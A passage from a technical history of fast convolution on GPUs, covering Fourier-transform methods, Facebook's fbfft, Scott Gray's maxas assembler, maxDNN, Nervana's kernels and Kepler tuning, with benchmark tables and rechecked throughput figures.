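The smallest gain came in the layer with 16×16 filters and 3 input channels, and the largest in the layer with 4×4 filters and 1,024 input channels, so filter size did not decide which of these layers gained most. The cost model gives an r of about 23 for the layer with 16×16 filters and only 6 for the one with 4×4 filters. But the matrix products sum over the input channels, and with only three of them the GPU does very little arithmetic on each number it loads, so e falls sharply. Having many input channels keeps the multiplication efficient and also spreads the work of the inverse transforms over more channels.

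### Memory, image sizes and strides

The program has to hold the transforms of all images, filters and outputs of a layer at once. Using the symmetry, Mathieu and colleagues put the workspace in bytes at

$$4H(H+1) \times (NC + NK + KC)$$

For typical layers this comes to:

| Images | Input channels | Filters | Image width | Workspace |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 128 | 96 | 256 | 16 | 76 MB |
| 128 | 96 | 256 | 32 | 294 MB |
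| 64 | 96 | 256 | 64 | 784 MB |
| 128 | 256 | 384 | 16 | 196 MB |
| 128 | 256 | 384 | 32 | 761 MB |

The layers took turns using the same workspace, so it only had to be big enough for the largest layer. The backward passes had to recompute several transforms from the forward pass, because storing them for every layer would have taken too much memory.

These amounts were modest for a card with 6 GB, but networks with large images needed much more memory. The second layer of VGG, with images 224 pixels wide, would need 5.4 GB for a minibatch of 128. Padding the filters also increases memory use. In the second row of the table, the padded filters take up 104 MB, compared with 5 MB for the original weights.

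Part of VGG's 5.4 GB comes from rounding image widths up to powers of two, the only widths the custom FFT handled. A 224-pixel image needed a transform of width 256, and an image of width 34 needed one of width 64, which has 3.5 times the image's area. Width 34 commonly arises when a layer with 3×3 filters pads a 32×32 image by one pixel on each side to preserve its size. With the channel numbers of the worked layer, the rounding alone would then eliminate the Fourier method's saving, because the method would take about 19,100 FLOPs per pairing, compared with 18,400 for direct convolution.

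Strides also remained a problem. *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) notes that padding the filters is most wasteful in strided layers. Vasilache and colleagues, who built the next Fourier implementation, left the strided first layer of each network to cuDNN.

### Cutting the image into blocks

Overlap-and-add is a standard signal-processing method for convolving a signal with a much shorter filter. *Very Efficient Training of Convolutional Neural Networks using Fast Fourier Transform* (Highlander and Rodriguez, 2016) applied it to convolution layers. The program cuts the image into blocks as wide as the filter, R pixels, and pads each block with zeros to almost twice that width so that the convolution does not wrap around. It then convolves each block with the filter using small transforms. Each result is wider than its block, so adjacent results overlap by R − 1 pixels,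 and adding them where they overlap gives the full convolution.

The logarithm in the cost now depends on the filter instead of the image. For a 256×256 image and a 5×5 filter, Highlander and Rodriguez compare 25 operations per pixel for direct convolution, 8 for a full-size FFT and 2.3 for overlap-and-add. They measured a speedup of up to 16.3 times over direct convolution, with 8×8 filters on a 224×224 image. They had reported a maximum speedup of 50.4 times in the abstract of an earlier version, from September 2015.

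Neither figure applies to training on a GPU. The 2016 tests ran on a single thread with one-channel images, so the program never summed over channels before the inverse transform. The operation counts also leave out the products, which account for most of the arithmetic in a layer with many channels. A block padded to twice its width has about four frequencies for every pixel, so using blocks as small as the filter would nearly quadruple the arithmetic for the products.

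Larger blocks avoid most of this. Nine blocks of 14×14 pixels, each with a 16×16 transform, cover the earlier 34×34 image with 2,304 frequencies instead of 4,096. For the 3×3 layer, this raises r from just under 1 to about 1.9. Small blocks also need less workspace if the program processes only some of them at a time. Vasilache and colleagues had proposed a closely related scheme with overlapping input tiles in December 2014.

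Fourier convolution is still useful for some layers with small filters. Fu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Memory-efficient Im2win Convolution with Multi-precision Support*, timed the methods in a later version of cuDNN on an RTX 3090. In 32-bit arithmetic, a Fourier kernel was the fastest on four of twelve layers, three of them with 3×3 filters. Fourier convolution is also used in sequence models whose filters are as long as their input. Wang, Gupta and Prasanna (2026), in *Enabling Long FFT Convolutions on Memory-Constrained FPGAs via Chunking*, used overlap-and-add to convolve sequences of 450,000 entries with filters of the same length on an FPGA with 2.8 MB of on-chip memory.

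## fbfft: a Fourier transform written for small images (2014)

In December 2014, a year after their first FFT program, Michael Mathieu and Yann LeCun joined Nicolas Vasilache and three other colleagues at Facebook AI Research in publishing two implementations of Fourier convolution for the Torch framework. The first was a pipeline built from Nvidia's libraries. The second replaced Nvidia's FFT library with fbfft, a Fourier transform that the group wrote from scratch for the small images in convolutional networks. The group compared the pipeline with cuDNN 1.0 on thousands of layer shapes, and then compared fbfft with the pipeline.

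### A pipeline built from Nvidia's libraries

Both versions transform each channel once and reuse the result, as Mathieu and colleagues had done in 2013. The forward pass has five steps:

1. The program pads images and filters with zeros to a common size, and cuFFT transforms every channel. Because the inputs are real numbers, the program stores only about half of the frequencies.
2. A transposition reorders the data. At first, all frequencies of one channel sit side by side in memory. Afterwards, all images and channels at one frequency sit side by side, forming an N × C matrix.
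3. For each frequency, a cuBLAS routine called CGEMM (GEMM for complex numbers) multiplies this matrix by the C × K matrix of the filters. This also sums over the input channels.
4. A second transposition restores the original order.
5. cuFFT transforms the results back, and the program crops them.

cuFFT builds its transforms from routines for lengths 2, 3, 5 and 7. For a length with any other prime factor it falls back on a slower method, and a badly chosen length can reduce efficiency tenfold. Padding with more zeros gives a better length, but it also leaves more frequencies to transpose and multiply.

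The program makes this choice with an autotuner. The first time it runs a layer of a given shape, it times a few dozen strategies and saves the fastest. For an image 27 pixels wide, the candidate transform lengths are 27, 28, 30 and 32. The strategies also differ in whether cuBLAS multiplies all the matrices in one batch or in separate calls. For a layer with 13×13 images, the autotuner chose a 13×14 transform.

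Vasilache and colleagues timed each step on a K40. These are the times for the forward pass of a layer with 128 images of 32×32 pixels, 128 input channels and 128 filters of 9×9:

| Step | Time (ms) |
|---|---:|
| Transforming the filters | 3.07 |
| Transforming the images | 3.08 |
| Three transpositions | 2.65 |
| CGEMM | 4.40 |
| Inverse transforms | 3.49 |
| Total | 16.69 |

The transforms account for about 12% of this layer's FLOPs, using Dubout and Fleuret's estimate of the number of operations in an FFT, but they took 58% of the time. CGEMM ran at about 2.1 TFLOPS, or 48% of the K40's peak. At the card's full bandwidth, reading the images once and writing their transforms once takes about 0.5 milliseconds. cuFFT took 3.1 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth doesn't explain why the transforms were so slow.

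The balance was even worse in a layer with 128×128 images, 3 input channels and 96 filters of 11×11. With 96 output channels per image and only 3 input channels, the layer needs many inverse transforms but little multiplication for each one. Vasilache and colleagues instead blamed the padding of the filters from 11×11 to 128×128, but their own timings suggest that this mattered little. Transforming the padded filters took 0.9 milliseconds, while the inverse transforms of the output took 36.5.

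### 8,232 layers and one famous number

For the comparison with cuDNN 1.0, Vasilache and colleagues ran 8,232 layers, covering every combination of four minibatch sizes (1 to 128), seven input channel counts and seven filter counts (1 to 256 each), six filter widths (3 to 13) and seven output widths (1 to 64). They averaged the results over the three training passes.

With 3×3 filters, the pipeline was often slower than cuDNN. The FFT saves little arithmetic on such small filters, and the pipeline has to launch several kernels that each read and write main memory. It did best on the largest problems, where it was up to 1.84 times as fast as cuDNN. The maximum speedup was 5.33 times for 5×5 filters and 23.54 times for 13×13. Some runs failed because they ran out of memory or hit unexplained problems in cuFFT.

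The last of these speedups appears in the paper's abstract as "up to 23.5×", with a note that it came from a synthetic configuration. None of the five standard ImageNet networks has 13×13 filters. The closest are the 11×11 filters in the first layers of AlexNet and OverFeat, which the group left to cuDNN because those layers have a stride of 4. All 8,232 test layers have a stride of 1.

A speedup of this size is plausible for such a layer. To compute a 64×64 output with 13×13 filters, direct convolution needs 1.38 million FLOPs per pairing of an input channel with a filter. If the program pads the 76×76 input to 80×80, the products at all frequencies need about 26,000 FLOPs per pairing. With enough channels, the transforms add little to the total and r is about 50, so the pipeline could run at half of cuDNN's efficiency and still be 25 times as fast.

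Facebook released the code in January 2015 with a post titled Facebook AI Research's *FAIR open sources deep-learning modules for Torch*. That month, JetsonHacks' *Facebook AI Research open sources deep-learning CUDA extensions* (2015) summarised the announcement as claiming a speedup of over 20 times, compared with the fastest public code, in training "popular architectures". The measured gains on popular architectures were far smaller. The raw timings, which soumith (2014), in *benchmarks prelim*, posted that December, cover all convolution layers and all three passes on a K40, with 128 images per minibatch:

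| Network | Torch's own kernels (ms) | cuDNN 1.0 (ms) | cuda-convnet2 (ms) | cuFFT pipeline (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 561 | 469 | 307 | 284 |
| OverFeat (fast) | 1,692 | 1,601 | 1,283 | 1,234 |

The pipeline ran AlexNet 1.65 times as fast as cuDNN and OverFeat 1.30 times as fast. Its gains over cuda-convnet2, the fastest public code, were only 8% and 4%. cuda-convnet2 was faster in OverFeat's data-gradient pass, taking 399 milliseconds against the pipeline's 460.

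### Checking the throughput figures

For five single layers, Vasilache and colleagues also reported throughput in trillions of multiply-adds per second. According to their formula, this is the number of multiply-adds in direct convolution divided by the run time:

$$\frac{N \times C \times K \times R^2 \times (H - R + 1)^2}{\text{time}}$$

The printed values don't match the formula. One layer takes 128 images of 13×13 pixels with 384 input channels and applies 384 filters of 3×3, so its valid output is 11×11. Direct convolution takes 20.6 billion multiply-adds, and the pipeline's forward pass took 21.35 milliseconds, which gives 0.96 trillion per second. The paper prints 1.34 trillion because it counts all 13×13 input positions instead of the 11×11 outputs. The printed values for the two backward passes also count the input positions.

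The overcount grows with the filter's width relative to the image. It is a factor of 1.4 in this layer, 1.8 for 9×9 filters on 32×32 images, and 2.6 for 7×7 filters on 16×16 images.

A second error has the opposite effect. Vasilache and colleagues compared their multiply-adds with the K40's peak of 4.29 TFLOPS, which counts each multiply-add as two FLOPs, so the correct peak is 2.15 trillion multiply-adds per second. They concluded that, on three of the five layers, direct convolution would have to exceed the chip's peak to match the pipeline. With both corrections, this still clearly holds for two of those layers, while for the layer with 16×16 images the required speed is close to the peak.

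For example, the paper reports 7.49 trillion multiply-adds per second for the forward pass of the layer with 64×64 images and 9×9 filters. It lists 64 filters, but the value is consistent only with 128, the number in Chintala's benchmark. Counting only the 56×56 valid outputs lowers the rate to 5.7 trillion, or 11.5 effective TFLOPS, which is 2.7 times the chip's peak. The arithmetic reduction r is about 25, so e is about 11%. Mathieu and colleagues' program had reached about 10% on its 7×7 layer, so even with Nvidia's tuned libraries, most of the saving in arithmetic still did not translate into speed.

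### One warp per transform

cuFFT was a poor fit for several reasons. Scientific computing and signal processing mostly use much larger transforms than a convolution layer does, and Nvidia had tuned the library accordingly. It needed the padded images and filters as separate copies in memory, and it reserved further memory for each type of transform. Because the library is closed source, Facebook's programmers couldn't change any of this.

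fbfft takes advantage of the small size of the images. A row of up to 32 pixels fits into a single warp, with one number per thread. The numbers stay in registers for the whole calculation. Threads exchange them with shuffle instructions, which Nvidia introduced with Kepler and which let the threads of a warp pass values to each other without going through shared memory.

At each step, every thread exchanges numbers with a partner. One of the two keeps the sum, and the other keeps the difference, multiplied by a constant called a twiddle factor. With only four threads, the signal (1, 2, 3, 4) from the earlier example goes through these stages:

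| | Thread 0 | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Thread 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After exchanging with the thread two places away | 4 | 6 | −2 | 2i |
| After exchanging with the neighbouring thread | 10 | −2 | −2 + 2i | −2 − 2i |

In the first exchange, thread 3 computes 2 − 4 = −2 and multiplies it by its twiddle factor, −i, to get 2i. The last row contains the correct transform with frequencies 1 and 2 swapped. One more shuffle puts them in order. A row of 32 pixels takes five exchanges.

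The threads exchange their twiddle factors in the same way, so each thread computes only one at the start. For lengths 16 and 32, loading the factors from memory was 15% and 20% faster, because arithmetic was the bottleneck. For rows of up to 256 pixels, each thread holds up to eight numbers.

To transform a whole image, fbfft transforms the rows, swaps rows and columns through shared memory, and transforms the columns. The symmetry of real inputs saves about half of the work in both stages:

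- In the first stage, fbfft packs two rows into one complex transform, with one row as the real part and the other as the imaginary part, and separates the results afterwards.
- In the second stage, it needs only 17 of the 32 columns of a 32×32 image. Seventeen is an awkward number to divide among threads, so fbfft reserves threads for 16 columns and handles the extra one separately. This raised performance by 30%.

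fbfft also avoids some of the copying around the transform. A thread whose position lies outside the image simply uses a zero instead of loading a pixel, so no padded copy has to exist in memory. And fbfft writes its output with rows and columns already swapped, which saves a full transposition of the data.

### How much faster fbfft was

Measured on the transform alone, fbfft was 1.5 to 5 times as fast as cuFFT at the sizes typical of convolution layers. The speedup was largest for small batches and levelled off at around 1.4 times for very large ones. cuFFT was faster for two-dimensional 128×128 transforms in small batches.

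Vasilache and colleagues then put fbfft into the convolution pipeline and tested it on layers with 3×3 filters, six image widths from 13 to 64 pixels, and 16 to 128 images, channels and filters. Over the three passes, convolution became 1.51 times as fast on average and at least 1.21 times as fast in every case, even though fbfft handles only powers of two and so had to pad 57-pixel-wide images to 64. These tests cover single layers, although the abstract describes the gain as applying to whole networks.

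In soumith's later whole-network benchmarks on a Maxwell Titan X, fbfft took 104 milliseconds on AlexNet, against 177 for cuda-convnet2 and 231 for the second release of cuDNN. On OverFeat it took 342 milliseconds, against 723 and 810 respectively. On VGG it gave practically no gain over cuDNN.

These times allow a rough check of the 1.5-fold gain. Between the K40 and the Titan X, cuda-convnet2 became 1.7 times as fast on AlexNet, and Facebook's Fourier code became 2.7 times as fast. If the new card sped up both equally, the switch from cuFFT to fbfft and other software improvements account for the remaining factor of 1.6. The same calculation for OverFeat gives 2.0. Both estimates are probably too high, because Krizhevsky had tuned cuda-convnet2 for Kepler and it may have benefited less from a Maxwell card.

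In April 2015 Chintala also published times for the five single layers, with 128 images per minibatch and a stride of 1. The table adds up the forward and backward times:

| Images | Channels | Filters | fbfft (ms) | cuda-convnet2 (ms) | cuDNN, second release (ms) |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 128×128 | 3 | 96 of 11×11 | 133 | 139 | 195 |
| 64×64 | 64 | 128 of 9×9 | 72 | 580 | 544 |
| 32×32 | 128 | 128 of 9×9 | 18 | 202 | 212 |
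| 16×16 | 128 | 128 of 7×7 | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| 13×13 | 384 | 384 of 3×3 | 27 | 37 | 43 |

The forward pass of the layer with 32×32 images took about 6 milliseconds. That works out to roughly 33 effective TFLOPS, about five times the card's peak. In the layer with the largest filters, fbfft was only slightly faster than cuda-convnet2, because that layer has only three input channels. fbfft was faster even with 3×3 filters when the images were small and there were many channels.

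### Where an outside test found the limits

Li and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and George Washington University, tested fbfft against six other implementations on a K40 GPU in 2016. In their standard test, they applied 64 filters of 11×11, at stride 1, to 64 images of 128×128 pixels. They then varied one of these quantities at a time.

fbfft was the fastest at every minibatch size and image size, by factors of 1.4 to 9.7, and at every number of filters, by 1.19 to 5.1. All these tests used 11×11 filters, though, which favours Fourier methods. The results changed when Li and colleagues varied the filter width. For filters narrower than 7 pixels, the third release of cuDNN was 1.21 to 2.62 times as fast as fbfft. For wider ones, fbfft was 1.15 to 19 times as fast as cuDNN, and its own run time hardly changed with the width. At strides above 1, fbfft couldn't run at all.

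Li and colleagues called fbfft the fastest implementation overall, but that ranking depends on which layers they tested. By 2016 the leading networks used mostly 3×3 and 1×1 filters, sizes at which cuDNN was fastest. They also did not include the number of input channels among the quantities that define a layer, although it heavily affects the performance of a Fourier method.

An algorithm with a low operation count still needs a good implementation to run fast. An FFT module for Theano, which uses the same approach as fbfft, was the slowest of the seven programs in most of these tests. It spent most of its time preparing data and moving it between the CPU and the GPU.

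fbfft also used the most memory, from 1.6 to 10.9 GB for a single layer. cuDNN needed at most 3.8 GB and cuda-convnet2 at most 2.1 GB. Vasilache and colleagues' design keeps two buffers each for the images, filters and outputs, one for the transforms and one for their transposed copies. As in the 2013 program, all layers share these buffers and the backward passes repeat earlier transforms. Keeping them would have cut the cost of the forward transforms by a third.

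### Shuffles, tiles and a better matrix multiplication

fbfft used only 60% of the available memory bandwidth. Shuffle instructions run on the load-store unit, the part of a multiprocessor that also moves data to and from memory, so the two kinds of work compete. In each clock cycle, a Kepler multiprocessor can perform 192 multiply-adds but only 32 shuffles. Vasilache and colleagues identified this unit as the first bottleneck. By keeping data out of shared memory, they had moved the pressure to another part of the chip.

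The main plan for improving fbfft further was tiling, which would split the input into overlapping tiles. Highlander and Rodriguez later tested a similar block method in which the results overlap instead. For the weight-gradient pass, the program would cut both the inputs and the errors into tiles and add up the partial results. Tiling would keep the transforms between 8 and 64 pixels wide, where fbfft had its largest advantage over cuFFT.

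Tiling does little to reduce the arithmetic in 3×3 layers, because smaller tiles need more products per output. Even ignoring the transforms' arithmetic, r for a 3×3 filter can't exceed about 4.0 with 32×32 tiles, or 2.5 with 8×8 tiles. With r this low, FFT convolution can beat a good direct kernel only if its multiplication step is nearly as efficient as that kernel.

Vasilache and colleagues had also started on that step, writing a CGEMM that reads the data in its original order and so doesn't need the transposed buffers. They suggested that a tool like maxas, Scott Gray of Nervana Systems' assembler for writing programs directly in the GPU's native instructions, could help with it. Facebook's public work on fbfft did not continue for long, and the last update to *fbcunn*, the Facebook AI Research repository that contains it, was in July 2017.

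## Assembly kernels for Maxwell GPUs: maxas, maxDNN and Nervana's library

Scott Gray wrote maxas to bring ordinary arithmetic on Nvidia's Maxwell chips as close to peak speed as possible. The convolution kernels that Gray and others built with it perform every FLOP of direct convolution, so r stays at 1 and only e can rise. Replacing a kernel that runs at 40% of peak can therefore make a layer at most 2.5 times as fast. But the gain doesn't depend on large filters, so it extends to the 3×3 and 1×1 layers where Fourier transforms save little or nothing.

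### What the CUDA compiler decides

Programmers normally write Nvidia kernels in CUDA C, an extension of C. Nvidia's compiler first translates the program into PTX, an intermediate language that changes little between GPU generations. A tool called ptxas then turns the PTX into SASS, the machine code of one particular generation. Programmers can write PTX by hand, but Nvidia has never released an assembler for SASS.

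*Understanding the GPU Microarchitecture to Achieve Bare-Metal Performance Tuning* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2017) describes what programmers cannot control when they write PTX. PTX uses placeholder registers, and ptxas assigns a physical register to each. PTX also cannot express control codes, so ptxas writes those too. SASS has contained these codes since Kepler, when Nvidia moved part of the scheduling logic from the chip into the program to save power. They determine, for example, how many cycles a warp waits before its next instruction.

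These decisions can noticeably change a program's speed. A contributor to the Nvidia forum thread *About "register bank-conflict"* maintains thousands of short integer routines and retimes them with each new CUDA toolkit. Each time, perhaps 5% of them run 5% to 25% faster or slower with unchanged source code. The cause is usually a different register assignment.

In *Tutorial: OpenCL SGEMM tuning for Kepler*, Nugteren (2014) tried to match the speed of Nvidia's cuBLAS library without assembly. SGEMM is matrix multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic, and OpenCL is an alternative to CUDA that also runs on other makers' chips. The best of Nugteren's ten kernels reached half the speed of cuBLAS. Nugteren concluded that going further would require control over registers and instruction order, which neither OpenCL nor CUDA offers.

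Nvidia's engineers tune their libraries in assembly, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so any algorithm outside those libraries is limited to the performance the compiler can reach. Convolution seems to have been in that position in 2014, even though Nvidia had just released cuDNN. In the forum thread *What's new in Maxwell 'sm_52' (GTX 9xx)?*, Gray remarked that cuDNN still used matrix multiplication in the style of MAGMA, an open-source linear algebra library. Gray wanted custom convolution kernels and a way to store weights in 16 or 8 bits, and wrote a new SGEMM as the starting point for both.

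### Gray's matrix multiplication, step by step

Gray's *Assembler for NVIDIA Maxwell architecture*, or maxas, turns SASS written as text into a program that the GPU can run. The goal was to make the mundane parts of a kernel, such as address calculations, about as easy to write as in CUDA C, while giving the programmer full control over the parts that determine its speed. Gray's SGEMM multiplies two matrices, A and B, as follows:

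1. The program divides the output matrix into blocks of 64×64 numbers and assigns 64 threads, or two warps, to each block. Each thread computes an 8×8 patch of results and keeps the 64 running totals in registers throughout.
2. One warp loads data from A and the other from B. Every load fetches four neighbouring numbers at once (128 bits), so four loads per thread bring in a slice of 8 × 64 numbers from each matrix. Loads that fall outside a matrix return zeros, so its size doesn't have to be a multiple of 64.
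3. The threads copy the slices into shared memory, where both warps can read them. There is room for two slices of each matrix, so the next pair can arrive while the threads work on the current one. This is called double buffering.
4. For each of the eight steps in a slice, a thread reads eight numbers from A and eight from B and multiplies every number in the first group by every number in the second. That makes 64 multiply-adds on 16 loaded numbers.
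5. Reading shared memory takes more than 20 cycles, so the registers are double-buffered as well. While the 64 multiply-adds use one set of 16 inputs, the next 16 arrive in another set.
6. At the end, the threads rearrange their results through shared memory so that each warp writes to neighbouring addresses in main memory.

The 8×8 patch keeps the number of loads low. A thread that computed a single result would need two new numbers for every multiply-add. With an 8×8 patch, it needs one new number for every four multiply-adds. Each load instruction fetches four numbers, so the thread needs only one load for every 16 multiply-adds.

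Some details would be hard to control from CUDA C. In step 2, each of the four loads has its own address register. If they shared one, the thread would have to wait for each load to finish, possibly for hundreds of cycles, before it could safely change the address for the next. The separate addresses take three extra registers, and Gray could check that these were available.

JieRen98's *SGEMM-SASS-Annotation* notes line by line what the program's registers hold, and its listing includes the control codes. The instruction that fetches the thread's number takes an unpredictable time, so its control code sets a numbered barrier. The first instruction that needs the result waits for that barrier. Ordinary arithmetic takes a fixed six cycles on Maxwell, so a wait count is enough.

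The totals and the two sets of inputs take up 96 registers. According to Lavin, a thread uses 127 registers once addresses and other variables are included. This leaves room for only 16 of the 64 warps that a multiprocessor can hold. Sixteen was plenty, because when Gray profiled the kernel, an average of 15 were ready to execute an instruction.

### Four register banks and a small cache

Maxwell's registers are divided into four banks. A register's bank is the remainder when its number is divided by four, so R64 is in bank 0, R65 in bank 1 and R68 in bank 0. In each cycle an instruction can read only one value from each bank. A multiply-add reads three registers, which hold a number from A, a number from B and the running total. If two of these registers are in the same bank, the instruction needs an extra cycle.

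The 128-bit loads make some conflicts unavoidable because each load fills four consecutive registers, one in every bank. The eight numbers from A, in R64 to R71, therefore occupy two registers in each bank, as do the eight from B, in R72 to R79. Of the 64 pairs a thread multiplies, 16 share a bank. If each of these added a cycle, 64 multiply-adds would take 80 cycles and e could not exceed 80%.

Gray could still choose the register for each running total, and arranged the totals so that they added no further conflicts. For the other 16, Gray used Maxwell's reuse cache, which can keep a value from one instruction for the next, so that the next one doesn't have to read the bank again. A flag in the SASS instruction switches it on. In another thread, *".reuse" in SASS instructions*, Gray wrote that programmers have very little control over these flags when they compile with ptxas. Even in maxas,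 Gray found it easier to reorder the instructions and let the assembler set the flags.

The order matters because the cache only helps if the previous instruction used the same value. In this example, the register numbers of the totals are only illustrative:

| Multiply-add | Inputs | Running total | Banks without reuse | Banks with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | R64 × R73 | R2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
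| Second | R64 × R72 | R3 | 0, 0, 3 (conflict) | 0, 3 |

The first instruction reads R64 without a conflict and leaves it in the cache. The second needs both R64 and R72, which are in bank 0, but it gets R64 from the cache and reads only R72 from the bank.

If a thread works through its 8×8 patch row by row, keeping the number from A in the cache, 14 of the 16 conflicts disappear. The last two occur at the start of a row, when the cache doesn't yet hold the right number. Reversing direction on every other row removes these too.

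Gray then added a spiral to this back-and-forth path, which raised cache use from 39% to 49%. The multiply-adds already had no conflicts among themselves, but Gray had noticed that memory instructions hold their registers for at least 20 cycles, and suspected that they were colliding with multiply-adds that ran in the meantime. Reading from the banks less often makes such collisions less likely.

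Reuse also saves power. Gray developed the kernel on a GTX 750 Ti, a small Maxwell card, where it drew 98% to 99% of the power limit. Another forum member reported never getting a CUDA program above 70%. An instruction order that reused fewer values lowered the clock from 1,320 to 1,306 MHz. So e and P aren't fully independent, because a kernel that keeps every core busy can force the chip to lower its clock speed.

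The finished SGEMM reached 1,658 billion FLOPs per second on this card. The peak for its 640 cores at 1,320 MHz is 1,690 billion, so the efficiency e was 98%. Gray reported that his SGEMM was 3% to 4% faster than cuBLAS for large matrices. On a GTX 980 overclocked to 1,640 MHz, it reached 6.22 TFLOPS, or 93% of peak, while cuBLAS reached 5.99 TFLOPS, or 89%. Gray attributed the lower efficiency to the test, in which even matrices 8,192 numbers wide didn't quite fill the card's 16 multiprocessors. For small matrices, his version could be twice as fast as cuBLAS because its smaller blocks spread the work over more of the chip.

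For large matrices, then, Nvidia had left very little room for improvement. Convolution was a better target.

### maxDNN: turning SGEMM into a convolution

In January 2015, four months after Gray's posts, Lavin published maxDNN, a convolution kernel derived from Gray's SGEMM. It takes its data layout from Krizhevsky's cuda-convnet2, which stores the same pixel of all images side by side, so one pixel position across 64 images looks like a row of 64 numbers in a matrix. The other matrix holds the weights of 64 filters. A 64×64 block of the output contains the results of 64 filters on 64 images at one position.

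Convolution differs from matrix multiplication mainly in its memory addressing. In SGEMM, the next row is always a fixed distance away in memory, but in a convolution the address has to jump at the end of each filter row and each channel. cuDNN 1.0 calculated these addresses in the kernel.

maxDNN looks them up in a table of precomputed offsets. Take the 4×4 image from the unrolling example, with its pixels numbered 1 to 16. Wherever a 3×3 filter lies, the nine pixels under it are 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 places after the first one. If the filter starts at pixel 6, adding these offsets gives pixels 6, 7, 8, 10 and so on up to 16. A single table with C × R² entries therefore serves every position in the layer, and the inner loop only has to add an offset to a starting address.

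According to Lavin, floating-point instructions make up 98.3% of maxDNN's inner loop, compared with 98.8% in Gray's SGEMM. These shares presumably exclude instructions that the scheduler can issue in the same cycle as a multiply-add, because every 64 multiply-adds need four loads from shared memory, and counting every instruction would give at most 94%.

On a GTX 980 with 128 images per minibatch, Lavin measured these efficiencies on the convolution layers of AlexNet:

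| Program | Lowest e | Highest e |
|---|---:|---:|
| cuDNN, release candidate of version 2 | 32.5% | 57.6% |
| maxDNN | 93.4% | 95.5% |

maxDNN was thus 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on the layer. A perfect direct kernel could have added only 5% to 7% more speed on the same card, so there was little left to gain from raising e.

A profile that Lavin published with the code can be used to check e. In the version tested, AlexNet's first layer applies 64 filters of 11×11 to three channels and produces 55×55 outputs. For 128 images, direct convolution takes 9.00 billion multiply-adds. The multiprocessors spent a combined 75.5 million cycles on the layer. With 128 cores each, they could have performed 9.66 billion multiply-adds in that time, so e is 93%.

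The profiler's figure is slightly higher, about 94.6%, because it includes wasted work. The profiler counted 9.14 billion floating-point instructions. Each output of this layer is a sum of 3 × 121 = 363 products, but the kernel works in slices of eight, so it rounds up to 368. It also does one multiplication per output to scale the result, which accounts exactly for the rest of the count.

Efficiency fell to 70.3% in the first layer of OverFeat, which has 96 filters. maxDNN handles filters in blocks of 64, so it needs two blocks and leaves a quarter of their 128 places empty. Dividing 70.3% by three quarters gives 93.7%, about the same as in the other layers. A version with blocks of 32 filters would avoid this waste, although smaller blocks reuse each loaded number less often.

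maxDNN only performed the forward pass. In training, where the three passes take roughly equal time, doubling the speed of one of them makes the whole step only 1.2 times as fast. Lavin expected the same techniques to work for the backward passes but did not test this. A minibatch of 128 also suits the layout especially well, and the results say nothing about the smaller minibatches on which cuda-convnet2 had performed poorly.

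### Nervana's library for all three passes

Nervana Systems, a start-up that was designing its own deep learning chip, supplied the missing passes in 2015. Its Python library, *nervanagpu*, has matrix multiplication, convolution and pooling kernels built with maxas. Nervana gave the convolutions the same features and arguments as cuDNN's, and wanted the library to be easy to build into other frameworks. It published the full assembly source, and Nvidia donated several Titan X cards for the benchmarks.

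The library can store numbers in 16 bits (fp16) and do the arithmetic in 32 bits. This halves the data moved between main memory and the chip but doesn't change r or P, since the cores execute the same multiply-adds at the same rate. The library also offers stochastic rounding for fp16, which rounds a number up or down at random, with better odds for the nearer value. This preserves small weight changes on average, whereas ordinary rounding can discard them at every training step.

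Most convolution layers apply a function called ReLU to their outputs, replacing negative numbers with zero. The convolution kernel can also save time by doing this before it writes the results, so a separate kernel doesn't have to read and write them all again.

Nervana reported whole-network throughput in TFLOPS on a Maxwell Titan X. The backward column combines the data-gradient and weight-gradient passes. The minibatch is 128 images, or 64 for VGG.

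| Network | Forward, fp32 | Backward, fp32 | Forward, fp16 | Backward, fp16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 5.70 | 4.60 | 6.04 | 5.36 |
| OverFeat | 5.75 | 5.14 | 6.13 | 5.92 |
| VGG | 5.68 | 4.43 | 5.98 | 5.42 |

The card's peak at its boost clock is 6.6 TFLOPS, so in fp32 the forward pass ran at 86% to 87% of peak and the backward passes at 67% to 78%. Lavin's expectation was only partly right, since the backward passes were less efficient. They also gained more from fp16, 15% to 22% compared with 5% to 7% for the forward pass, which suggests that data movement limited them more.

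On the same type of card and the same networks, Nervana's fp32 kernels took 109 milliseconds for AlexNet, compared with 104 for fbfft, Facebook's Fourier code. Nervana's direct method nearly matched fbfft on AlexNet without reducing the arithmetic, although fbfft kept a lead of about 18% on OverFeat. On VGG, where fbfft had brought almost no gain over cuDNN, the direct kernels worked about as well as on the other networks. Nervana later used the same assembler for its Winograd kernels, which also raised r.

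### Unused speed on Kepler

nervanagpu runs only on Maxwell and later chips. Nervana's explanation was that older architectures are not well suited to this kind of optimisation. Zhang and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Georgia Tech, showed in 2017 that Kepler had a good deal of unused speed too, but getting at it took different tricks.

They first had to work out Kepler's instruction format. Nvidia publishes a disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable text. They generated about 2,300 instructions, flipped each instruction's 64 bits one at a time and checked how the disassembler's output changed. If flipping a bit changed the instruction's name, that bit belonged to the operation code. They then timed short test programs to find out what the control codes do.

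The largest obstacle was that a third of Kepler's cores stay idle unless instructions are issued in pairs. An earlier study had reached 132 multiply-adds per cycle, out of a possible 192. Zhang and colleagues found that the best pattern was one instruction alone, then two pairs, then another alone. This pattern issues six multiply-add instructions in four cycles, exactly enough to fill all the cores, and it reached 186 multiply-adds per cycle. Each pair would normally read six registers from only four banks, so the instruction order also had to let the two instructions share inputs.

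They added their optimisations to a matrix multiplication kernel one at a time on a K20m, a Kepler card for data centres:

| Change | Gain in speed |
|---|---:|
| Registers assigned to avoid bank conflicts | about 10% |
| 128-bit loads from main memory | 27–35% |
| Loads through the texture cache | 5–12% |
| Issuing multiply-adds in pairs | 84–106% |

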